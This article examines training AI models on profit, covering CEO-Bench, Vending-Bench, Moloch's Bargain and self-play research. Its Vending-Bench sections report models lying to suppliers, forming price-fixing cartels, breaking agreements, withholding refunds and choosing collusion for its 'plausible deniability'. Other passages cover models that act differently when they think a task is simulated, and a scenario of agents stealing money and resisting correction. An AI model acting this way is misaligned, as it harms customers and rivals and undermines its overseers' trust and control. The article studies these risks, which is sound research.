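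Here s is the agent's current situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later results count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts the value of s because the agent can't control where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale however far ahead the agent looks.

Suppose the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent can reach an outcome in one step and stay there. If the agent can reach one outcome, its power is 0.5. If it can reach three, it can pick the one that best suits its goal, and the best of three random values averages 0.75. For n outcomes the average is n/(n + 1), so each new option adds less than the one before.

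Money can widen that choice. Suppose a traveller can afford a ticket to only one town, and another $100 would add two more to choose from. Before anyone knows what the traveller wants, the extra $100 raises the average value of the best affordable town from 0.5 to 0.75. It makes no difference in the one case in three where the first town was already the best.

This kind of power describes an agent's situation and implies nothing about what the agent wants. It also depends on which goals the average includes. If the only goal were to be switched off, being switched off would count as the most powerful position. Turner and colleagues then proved theorems about when gaining power is the best policy for most goals.

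No program can compute this number outside a toy world, because nobody can list every outcome an agent could reach. A developer who wanted to reward power would need a stand-in, such as territory in a game, the number of computers an agent controls, or money, which is the easiest of these to count.

### Told, tested, trained or kept

Developers and companies can use a profit figure in four ways, only one of which is strictly a stage of training.

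| Situation | What the profit figure does | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a model to maximise profit | Sets the goal in the prompt | None |
| Researchers test a model on profit | Gives the model a score to report | None |
| Developers train a model on profit | Serves as the reward | Changes them after every batch |
| A company keeps a model because it sells | Helps decide which model survives | None directly |

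*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of AI agents in markets, uses a prompt to tell a model to maximise total profit. The prompt also describes the market and shows the model the last 30 periods and its own notes. A prompt like this can change what a model does while the model is reading it, but it leaves the model itself unchanged for the next user.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, did train on profit. Their seller, a model with 30 billion weights, had three products, three possible buyers and seven messages in which to make its deals. Each buyer had a secret top price for each product and would buy at most one. The reward was the share of the possible profit margin that the seller captured:

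reward = (sale price − cost, added up over the items sold) / (list price − cost, added up over all items)

In one episode, the seller had three video recorders to sell, with a total possible margin of $277.91. It sold the first, which had cost $55.99, for $140. The $84.01 profit added 84.01/277.91, or 0.30, to its reward. If the seller had known every buyer's top price, it could have reached a total of about 0.88. Breaking a rule, for instance by quoting a price below cost, ended the episode with a reward of −1.

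After training, the seller equaled or beat models with around a trillion weights, both in the margin it captured and in how well it matched products to buyers. Liu and colleagues never rewarded good matching directly, but the model learned it because it was profitable.

Bansal and colleagues had less success with an open model of 27 billion weights. They restarted old runs of the wholesale business from a point in the last month of the quarter and had the model finish each one four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the old run and 0 if it didn't. On a business it had not seen before, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the same model without the training. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. The change in behaviour was clearer, with the trained model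 cancelling its customers' protection against short deliveries about once a quarter, down from nearly six times.

A business simulation built to test models can also train them with little extra work, because it already has a task, tools and a scoring program. Bansal and colleagues used the same simulator for both. Telling a model to make money can also lead to training, if developers save the transcripts of profitable runs and fine-tune a model on them. When Bansal and colleagues tried this with 65,235 tool calls from 44 high-profit runs by leading models, the student model broke down in 17 of 24 attempts to finish a quarter and never beat the original run. They suspect this was partly because the public transcripts left out the leading models' private reasoning, which a company training on its own models' transcripts would have.

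Sales shape a model more slowly. A company that launches eight versions of a model and keeps the best seller gains at most three bits, which is far too little to teach a skill but could be enough to favour a trait such as flattery. The effect would be much stronger if customer data became part of the reward, as thumbs-up ratings did for GPT-4o. Interconnects compares continual learning from users to the feeds of apps such as TikTok, which already learn by trial and error what keeps each person watching. It argues that continual learning suits the leading AI companies because their training would benefit from every interaction.

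### Why developers might want a profit-based reward

The best-known argument for rewards of this kind comes from David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human judges limit what a model can learn. A judge usually scores an action before anyone has seen its consequences, so the model can't discover a strategy that the judge undervalues. They imagine an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and it could have done better than its teachers only by testing its ideas against the world.

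They therefore want "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of an action. Their examples include profit, sales, income, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. "Power" is also on the list, but beside distance, speed and energy consumption, so they presumably mean the physical quantity.

Profit fits Silver and Sutton's programme well. They want agents that learn over months or years, during which a step may do harm at first and help later. A company's accounts add up the effects of thousands of such steps, so nobody has to grade each one. They also cite an argument that a single reward, pursued effectively enough in a complex world, could produce broad intelligence, because many skills would help to earn it. Running a business takes forecasting, negotiation, programming and some understanding of other people.

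Profit also has no maximum, so a model can keep improving at it, whereas a model that gets every mathematics problem right has nothing more to learn from them. But both teams that trained on profit gave up this advantage by capping the reward. Liu and colleagues gave no extra reward for selling above the list price, and Bansal and colleagues scored each quarter as either 1 or 0.

The commercial reason is simpler. A business that hires an agent to buy vegetables wants to make money from it, and approval training may not produce a good buyer or seller. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary models put being agreeable ahead of getting a good price. AI companies already train models for paid work in a broader sense. OpenAI's product announcement *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's ability to handle complex office work partly to training tailored to professional settings. Rewarding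 a model for making a good spreadsheet is still different from rewarding it for the money the spreadsheet makes.

### How CEO-Bench simulates a company

CEO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues built at Princeton University and first published in June 2026, shows what a profit-based environment might look like. An agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Each simulated week, it can use 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also search a database of the company's records.

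The simulator updates the company's cash every day:

change in cash = subscriptions + advertising income − computing − support − development and research − marketing

The customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a secret maximum price and a minimum quality that rises with the price, and subscribes only if the product meets both limits. The agent has to infer these limits from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network, while competitors keep raising what customers expect.

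Chen and colleagues used fixed rules for almost everything in their simulation because they wanted to avoid a weakness of Vending-Bench. In that earlier simulation, a language model played the suppliers and could reward an agent for making unrealistic promises.

They ran each model three times. These are some of the results from the July 2026 version of the paper:

| Who ran the company | Final cash in the best run | Bankruptcies |
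|---|---|---|
| A simple fixed strategy, with no language model | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

None of the other 11 models finished a run with more than it started with. On the project's web page, Chen and colleagues caution that one of the three runs behind Claude Fable 5's first results stopped because of a refusal, and that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes took over in the other two because of refusals.

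The fixed strategy had an advantage because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it and reported the best. It is the only entry in the table they had optimized for cash in this simulation. The language models had to work out how the market behaved as they went along.

Newer models have the same difficulty in the wholesale business. In the November 2026 results from Bansal and colleagues, three of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. GPT-6 Astra came first with $7,749, but a program that followed expert practice made $10,795. The models often understood a problem but failed to act on it. In one run, GPT-6 Astra recorded in its notes that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, then kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days. Better understanding alone would not close gaps like this, so developers have a reason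 to train on the outcome.

### Why profit is a poor proxy

CEO-Bench scores a model on the company's cash on day 500 and gives no value to a business that could carry on afterwards, so running the company down can be a good strategy. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had lost all its customers by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers partway through its best run.

Scores like these also leave out harm to other people unless the designers include it. CEO-Bench omits legal compliance and security, mainly to keep the simulation affordable. The seller that Liu and colleagues trained lost reward for quoting below cost or using the wrong format, but lying about a rival buyer would not have reduced its reward unless it put off the customer. *Business Arena* does record compliance violations, which appear among the mistakes of weaker models. A simulation can therefore make some misconduct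 unprofitable, but only the kinds that its designers thought of and could detect.

Profit is noisy as well. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, although all three began with the same random seed. When Bansal and colleagues used dollars directly as the reward, they counted a crashed run as a loss of $65,000, which could outweigh all the other results. Suppose one of four attempts crashes and the other three each lose $3,000. The average is −$18,500, so those three poor results are far above average, and training reinforces them. Over four updates, the share of runs that the model completed fell from 100% to 69% with the dollar reward, compared with 94% with the reward of 1 or 0.

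But a reward of 1 or 0 creates a different problem, because it ignores the size of a loss. An agent might be able to send a false invoice for $1,000, with a one in fifty chance of being caught and fined $60,000. Each false invoice would lose $200 on average, but if $1,000 is enough to beat the target, then in 49 cases out of 50 the fraud earns a reward of 1, and training will strengthen it. Even a dollar reward counts the proceeds of undetected fraud as ordinary profit, and a group of eight such attempts contains no fine about 85% of the time. If the fine would arrive only after the episode ends, the reward never includes it.

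The last difficulty is that the effects of a decision can take a long time to appear. A customer who leaves today may be reacting to a delivery from three weeks ago, and a real company can't repeat the same quarter four times to find out which decision mattered. Simulations avoid this by running faster than real life, but what a model learns in one is only as good as the simulated customers. Silver and Sutton see some benefit in the slowness of the real world, which they say may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

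### Adjusting the reward along the way

Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network should choose a general assistant's reward to suit each user's goal, rather than rewarding profit alone. They accept that an agent trained to maximize one number would be hard to steer. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and it would adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. They argue that people could correct a bad reward this way before it did great damage, much as managers change a target when they see employees gaming it. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods.

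Steven Byrnes replied in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He imagines a user who asks for help learning Spanish over five years, with exam results as the reward. A capable enough agent might make copies of itself to earn or steal as much money as possible. It could then spend the money on tutors, research into language teaching, or a bribe for the examiner. This is a case of instrumental convergence, since nobody has rewarded the agent for making money. Keeping profit out of the reward would therefore not prevent it.

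Byrnes thinks letting users adjust the reward doesn't help if every available combination of settings is dangerous. He calls such a system "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If the user's satisfaction counts towards the reward, the agent could also gain by pressuring or manipulating the user.

The disagreement is largely about how long people will be able to correct their mistakes. Byrnes agrees that developers can currently switch off an agent that misbehaves, change the reward and try again. In the comments on his essay, he expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of models like o3 this way. He warns about future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement and plan well enough to foresee and prevent correction. The agents that failed to keep broccoli in stock are far from planning that well in business, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were much better at getting round obstacles.

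He also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as a user's fitness over the next hour. That might remove much of the agent's reason to gather money or resist being switched off. But the agent would no longer learn to make long-term plans, and that ability is much of the appeal of a profit-based reward.

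## What models do when they are scored on money

Training a model to make money could make it less honest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with rewards close to profit, training models to win over customers, voters and readers. In most of the tests, the trained models misled or inflamed people somewhat more often than before. Moloch is the writer Scott Alexander's name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

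### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou used two open models with eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, the model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a pitch for it. In the other two tasks, it turned a candidate's biography into a campaign message or a news article into a social media post. Training worked like this:

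1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article, with some reasoning before each one.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies. Each of them read both messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the 20 preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it.

They did this for 1,024 items in each task and tested the result on another 1,024. The model copied only its own winning messages, so what it learned depended on which messages won. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the 20 people had written.

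The sales task has no prices, costs, returns or complaints. A pitch succeeds if simulated customers prefer it to another pitch for the same product, and that preference is only a rough stand-in for revenue.

Training usually made the messages more popular. Llama's new sales pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time, where equally good pitches would have won 50%. Qwen's pitches hardly improved, winning 50.1% or 50.5% of the time depending on the method. In the other two tasks, both models gained between 2.4 and 7.5 percentage points.

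El and Zou then had GPT-4o compare each message with its source and look for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages in which it found them.

| Harm | Model | Before training | After training on winners | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
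| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The one clear exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell while its posts became more popular. Llama's rate was almost five times Qwen's at the start, and the two rates were close after text feedback.

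The paper's best-known figures are the relative increases in its abstract, some of which combine results from different experiments. For example, the abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is Llama's gain in win rate, in percentage points, after training on winners, which raised its misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% is the increase in Llama's misrepresentation after text feedback. The election figures combine a gain for Llama with harms from Qwen. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, do both come from Qwen with text feedback.

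### How solid the result is

The evidence from sales is the weakest, because so few pitches were misleading. Qwen's increase was only about four or five pitches out of 1,024, with almost no gain in sales. Llama's increase is hard to distinguish from inconsistency in the judge, GPT-4o, which checked the pitches three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 after text feedback.

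Qwen's social media posts changed much more clearly. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, but GPT-4o found disinformation in 1.6 to 1.8% of the posts before training and in 4.7 to 4.9% after training with text feedback. In one example, a news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

Selecting winners can produce an effect like this without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model invents a feature in 1% of its pitches, and such a pitch beats an honest one 70% of the time. The model learns to copy the winning pitches, and about 1.4% of those will contain an invented feature. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't check a claim against the product description. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the description named no material, and nothing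 in the task could penalise the claim.

Picking the winner from two messages can at most roughly double the share that contain something made up. Qwen's disinformation on social media more than doubled after training on the winning messages, so the model may also have learned something broader from them, such as a more dramatic style.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country, instead of by biography. The messages again became more popular, but the harms were less consistent. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose 18% from its starting rate and populism rose 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell 6%. The audience therefore affects which harms increase, and populism rose most reliably.

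Populism is a more debatable entry on the list than a false death toll. El and Zou include it because it oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and sets groups against each other. In their example, a candidate who began as a "defender of our Constitution" became an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. But a real candidate might sincerely believe that such an assault is happening, and a speechwriter who wrote the line would not be lying.

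The gain in sales carried over to real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one written before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. But they never received a product, so they couldn't punish a false claim either. El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to reject fabrications, which might reduce the harm.

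The experiment gives fairly good evidence that training on an audience's preferences can increase dishonesty when the audience can't check what it reads. It doesn't show that every gain in sales comes with more dishonesty, or how large the effect would become over many rounds of training. Both models were also small and already dated.

AI companies can block some training of this kind on their own models. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job because it involved elections. They ran into no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

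### The business training that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic disclosed in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. The company found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 was more honest but worse at business in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs, which built the simulation, found no sign of the lies and power-seeking it had seen in other recent Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run spent more than $9,000 on an overpriced membership.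 It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated.

Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's weaker business results to greater trust in scammers and worse negotiating. Andon Labs found another likely cause. On the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, so it may have lost more information. Opus 4.8 did much better on a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

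The useful and harmful parts of the training may be hard to separate. A buyer who has learned to expect lies from suppliers will be harder to cheat, but may also treat lying as a normal part of the job. Anthropic wrote that it was working on new training to improve the model's business ability while keeping it honest.

This is important evidence because it concerns a frontier model and Anthropic acted on it at some commercial cost. But the account is only a few sentences long and doesn't describe the reward or give the size of the effect. The training may have scored negotiation or resistance to fraud without counting money. Business training is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 already behaved much like Opus 4.7, and the price-fixing continued after the training was removed.

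### Vending-Bench: models told to make money

In Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and keep a vending machine stocked. According to Epoch AI, the second version added difficulties such as hostile suppliers, and a model's main score is its balance at the end of the simulated year, averaged over five runs. The model's instructions are to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

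A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location and lets the models email one another and trade. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's tests, quotes an Arena prompt with a warning that only the most profitable agents will continue after a year and that the rest face shutdown.

Both games test finished models without training them, so the results reflect whatever mixture of training each model had already received.

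Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, averaged just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. Dishonest businesses use some of the same methods it did. Claude World reports that it told one supplier it bought "exclusively from you" while also ordering elsewhere, and got a 40% discount. It made up competitors' prices, and in its review of the year it listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel, an agreement to keep prices up that would be illegal in many countries.

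Andon Labs saw similar behaviour in Opus 4.7 and in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations. The models went beyond lying and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, which is unscrupulous and also fits a definition of power.

Opus 4.8 gave up most of this but still joined cartels. In one run, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation's rules did not forbid the plan, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. In another case, it turned down a similar plan as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse unethical actions because it feared the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model that behaves well because it fears punishment may behave differently if it believes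 it won't be punished.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, moved back towards the earlier pattern. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it lied to a supplier about a lower offer from a competitor and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

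In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which may explain part of the difference. But its emails were also more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8's to discuss coordination.

Ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain Fable 5's behavior. In one run, its written reasoning rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later included the option of proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". The model also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, regardless of how harmful it is. Alternatively, its training may have included more examples of refusing obvious fraud than of refusing quiet agreements between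 competitors.

### The record of Claude Opus 5

Opus 5, released in July 2026, made far more money than Opus 4.6. Its balance averaged $11,182 in the single-player game, as TechFeed reports, although TechRepublic attributes that figure to the competitive game, the Arena. In the Arena, Opus 5 ended with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol ($7,400) and well ahead of Kimi K3 ($3,200), an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

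Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals across the Arena runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, it did not disclose this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being instructed to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products between competitors.

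The number of broken agreements is a better measure of dishonesty towards rivals than of harm to customers. If two sellers agree to keep the price of a drink high and one secretly cuts it, customers gain. The totals also don't show how many agreements each model made, so a model may have broken few because it made few.

Opus 4.6 had promised some refunds that it did not pay. Opus 5 did not make false promises, but it ignored complaints that deserved a refund and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

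Misconduct and profit do not always go together. Fable 5 lied and colluded more than Opus 4.8 but finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. However, a single lie got Opus 4.6 its 40% discount. Training on profit would strengthen the tactics that make money in a particular simulation, so a developer would need to know which kinds of dishonesty are profitable there, as well as whether the most successful models are dishonest.

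### Instructions that invite ruthlessness

One objection is that the models did what they were told. A prompt that instructs them to do whatever it takes and threatens the losers with shutdown could reasonably suggest a game where bluffing is allowed. A model that bluffs in such a game may still be honest with a user who asks for help with a real shop.

The prompt can't fully explain the models' behavior, because models with the same instructions behaved differently. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in the runs where Fable 5 proposed them. The three models in the Opus 5 runs also differed in how often they kept their promises. Their training must have affected how they interpreted the instructions, or what they were willing to do to make money.

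The objection applies less to *Moloch's Bargain*, which found that models became more dishonest after training even though they were instructed to be truthful. The increases were small, however. The behaviour in Vending-Bench is much more elaborate, but the instructions encourage it. Running Vending-Bench with the same profit goal and an explicit order to obey the law and tell the truth would help to separate the effect of the instructions from that of training.

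Researchers were studying this conflict between goals and ethics before models could run a simulated business. In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a test built from 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. They labelled the scenes for power-seeking and for harms such as deception. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect rewards in the games behaved less ethically than one that chose actions at random, while prompts about morality made language models behave better. The games' writers chose which actions earned rewards, so the results partly reflect those choices. Vending-Bench results also partly reflect its designers' decision that ignoring customers would cost a business so little.

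### Models that know it is a simulation

Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If nobody real loses money, lying to a supplier may be no worse than bluffing at poker, and the tests would then be weak evidence of how the models would behave in real businesses.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't accept that a model's awareness that it is in a simulation makes its behaviour safe. According to TechFeed's summary, he argues that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established whether AI models can tell tests from real work as reliably.

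The Opus 4.8 system card reports a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model to tell real records of its use from artificial versions of the same tasks. The model was right 79% of the time, which is better than guessing, but it was still wrong about one time in five. A model that relaxed its standards whenever it believed a task was artificial would therefore sometimes relax them with real customers.

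In another experiment, Anthropic weakened the patterns inside Opus 4.8 that represent being tested, and the model's behaviour changed only modestly. This suggests that its generally good conduct did not depend mainly on knowing it was being tested. But the experiment used a broad set of simulated conversations, not Vending-Bench, where the temptation to cheat is stronger.

Most training on profit would also take place in simulations, and the reward would strengthen a successful lie whether or not the model thought the supplier was real. The danger would depend on how far the habit of lying spread. In Anthropic's earlier experiment on reward hacking, telling the model that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the misbehaviour that appeared elsewhere. A model that regards a business simulation as a game might likewise be ruthless only in games. Opus 4.7's training is a reason to doubt this,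 but Anthropic's short account doesn't establish how far the dishonesty spread beyond simulated business.

### Few runs and conflicting tests

Long simulations are expensive, so there are few of them. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap of at least 9 runs to 4, out of 12 each, would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs described its five Arena runs as a small sample and warned against reading too much into one evaluation. The many decisions within a run are not independent, because one early agreement can shape the rest of the year.

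Much of the evidence also consists of striking passages from the models' reasoning. These are good evidence that a model can behave a certain way, but they don't show how often it does. The counts of cartels and broken agreements are more useful for comparing models, but the rivals changed between sets of Arena runs, so a model that met a willing partner had more chances to collude than one that met GPT-5.5.

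Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In its July 2026 system card, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on an automated audit, which uses other AI models to set up and score a wide range of conversations. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs published the results with the 11 broken agreements five days after the release announcement. Both findings could be correct, because an average over many kinds of conversation can improve while behaviour stays bad in one narrow setting. The card's table of contents lists no Vending-Bench test, which would have covered this setting.

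## Competition between AI systems as a training signal

In Vending-Bench Arena, a model's earnings depend partly on what its rivals do. Developers can also train a model on a competitive reward, which depends on doing better than another AI system. Such a reward is attractive because the opponent can improve along with the model, which keeps the task hard. Many games also need no answer key, because the rules determine who won.

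A model also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, and this rarely happens against a well-matched opponent. In a game without draws, a model playing an equal opponent wins all or loses all of eight games less than 1% of the time.

### Self-play on simple games

Self-play means training a model against copies or earlier versions of itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the early 1990s, as DeepMind's Go programs did in the 2010s. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models with three games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards.

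One model played both sides, with a prompt telling it which side it was on. The winner's moves and reasoning earned a reward of 1 and the loser's earned −1, with 0 for a draw. Because some seats have an advantage, such as going first in tic-tac-toe, the training program subtracted a running average for that game and seat from each reward. If the first player averaged 0.3, a win counted as +0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model soon stopped reasoning before its moves, and its scores on other tests fell.

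The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning that were not used in training. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Average before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
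| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

To explain why tic-tac-toe and poker, surprisingly, help with mathematics, Liu and colleagues point to habits of reasoning that appear in both the games and mathematics. By GPT-4.1's classification, models late in training worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The gains were about ten points for the two Qwen base models and only one or two for models that had already had further training, so self-play may partly have drawn out habits that ordinary training would have drawn out anyway.

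A model that trained only against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did. It had probably learned that opponent's particular weaknesses, much as a model can learn the weaknesses of a fixed grader. Throughout training, the self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself. Two players that had stopped learning would also split their games evenly, so developers who use self-play need outside tests to tell whether the model is getting better.

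### Agon: trying to out-solve a rival

A mathematics problem has no opponent built in. Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, added one by giving the same problem to two models:

1. The drafter writes a solution.
2. The challenger reads a summary of that solution, without the final answer, and writes its own.
3. A program checks both answers against the key.
4. The models swap roles for the next batch.

The drafter's reward depends only on its own answer. The challenger's reward, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, is

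reward = 2c + c(1 − d)

where c is 1 if the challenger is right and d is 1 if the drafter is right. The challenger gets 3 for succeeding where the drafter failed, 2 if both are right, and 0 for a wrong answer.

Beliaev tried subtracting the drafter's score from the challenger's, but it barely helped. The drafter has finished by the time the challenger starts, so the subtraction takes away the same amount whatever the challenger writes. Multiplying the two terms instead makes a correct answer worth more after a bad draft, which changes what training strengthens.

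These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 300 hard problems that it had not seen in training:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 23% |
| GRPO | 30% |
| GRPO, with a second pass to revise its own answer | 35% |
| Two models, rewarded only for correct answers | 46% |
| Agon | 61% |

Reading another model's work accounts for much of the gain, and the competitive bonus seems to add another 15 points. But each figure comes from a single training run, and Beliaev chose the better order of the two models after seeing the test results. He also suggests that the bonus may work without any rivalry, by giving more weight to hard cases, because a challenger that reads a bad draft has a harder job. Agon's lead over GRPO also fell from 31 points for the smallest model to 12 for the larger Qwen3-4B.

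Agon still relies on an answer key, so it has only one of the two attractions of competition. Beliaev describes the models as grading each other's reasoning, but the drafter's reward depends only on its own answer, even when a flaw in its reasoning helps the challenger. This may be for the best, because if drafters earned reward when challengers failed, they would have a reason to write misleading solutions.

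In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said self-play had interested him because it needs computing power but no data. He thought the older kind, in which agents just compete, was "too narrow" and good mainly for skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. In his view, self-play was now used in related methods, including debate and prover-verifier training, where one model has an incentive to find mistakes in another's work. He also suggested that competition could make AI agents less alike, since an agent that sees its rivals all trying one approach has a reason to try another. The mathematics results from SPIRAL are some evidence that skills learned through self-play transfer more widely than he thought, at least in small models.

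### Two sellers

Whether competition teaches honesty or dishonesty depends on which one wins. Suppose two AI sellers divide 100 sales between them, and each can describe its product honestly or exaggerate. An exaggerator beats an honest seller by 60 to 40, and two sellers of the same kind split the sales evenly. This is how many sales a seller makes:

| | Rival is honest | Rival exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
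| Seller is honest | 50 | 40 |
| Seller exaggerates | 60 | 50 |

A seller that exaggerates gains 10 sales whether or not its rival does the same, so training on sales would push both sellers to exaggerate. Each would then be back to 50 sales, and their customers would be worse informed. *Moloch's Bargain* trained models under roughly these conditions, since its simulated customers could not check claims.

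Now suppose each seller checks the other's claims and exposes an exaggeration with chance q. The exposed seller drops to 20 sales and its rival gets 80. Against an honest rival, an exaggerator makes on average

60(1 − q) + 20q = 60 − 40q

An honest seller would make 50, so honesty earns more once q is above 0.25. The threshold is the same against a rival that exaggerates, where an honest seller makes 40(1 − q) + 80q, or 40 + 40q, and a second exaggerator would make 50 because the two would be in the same position. At q = 0.5 the original result is reversed, and the honest seller makes 60 while the exaggerator makes 40.

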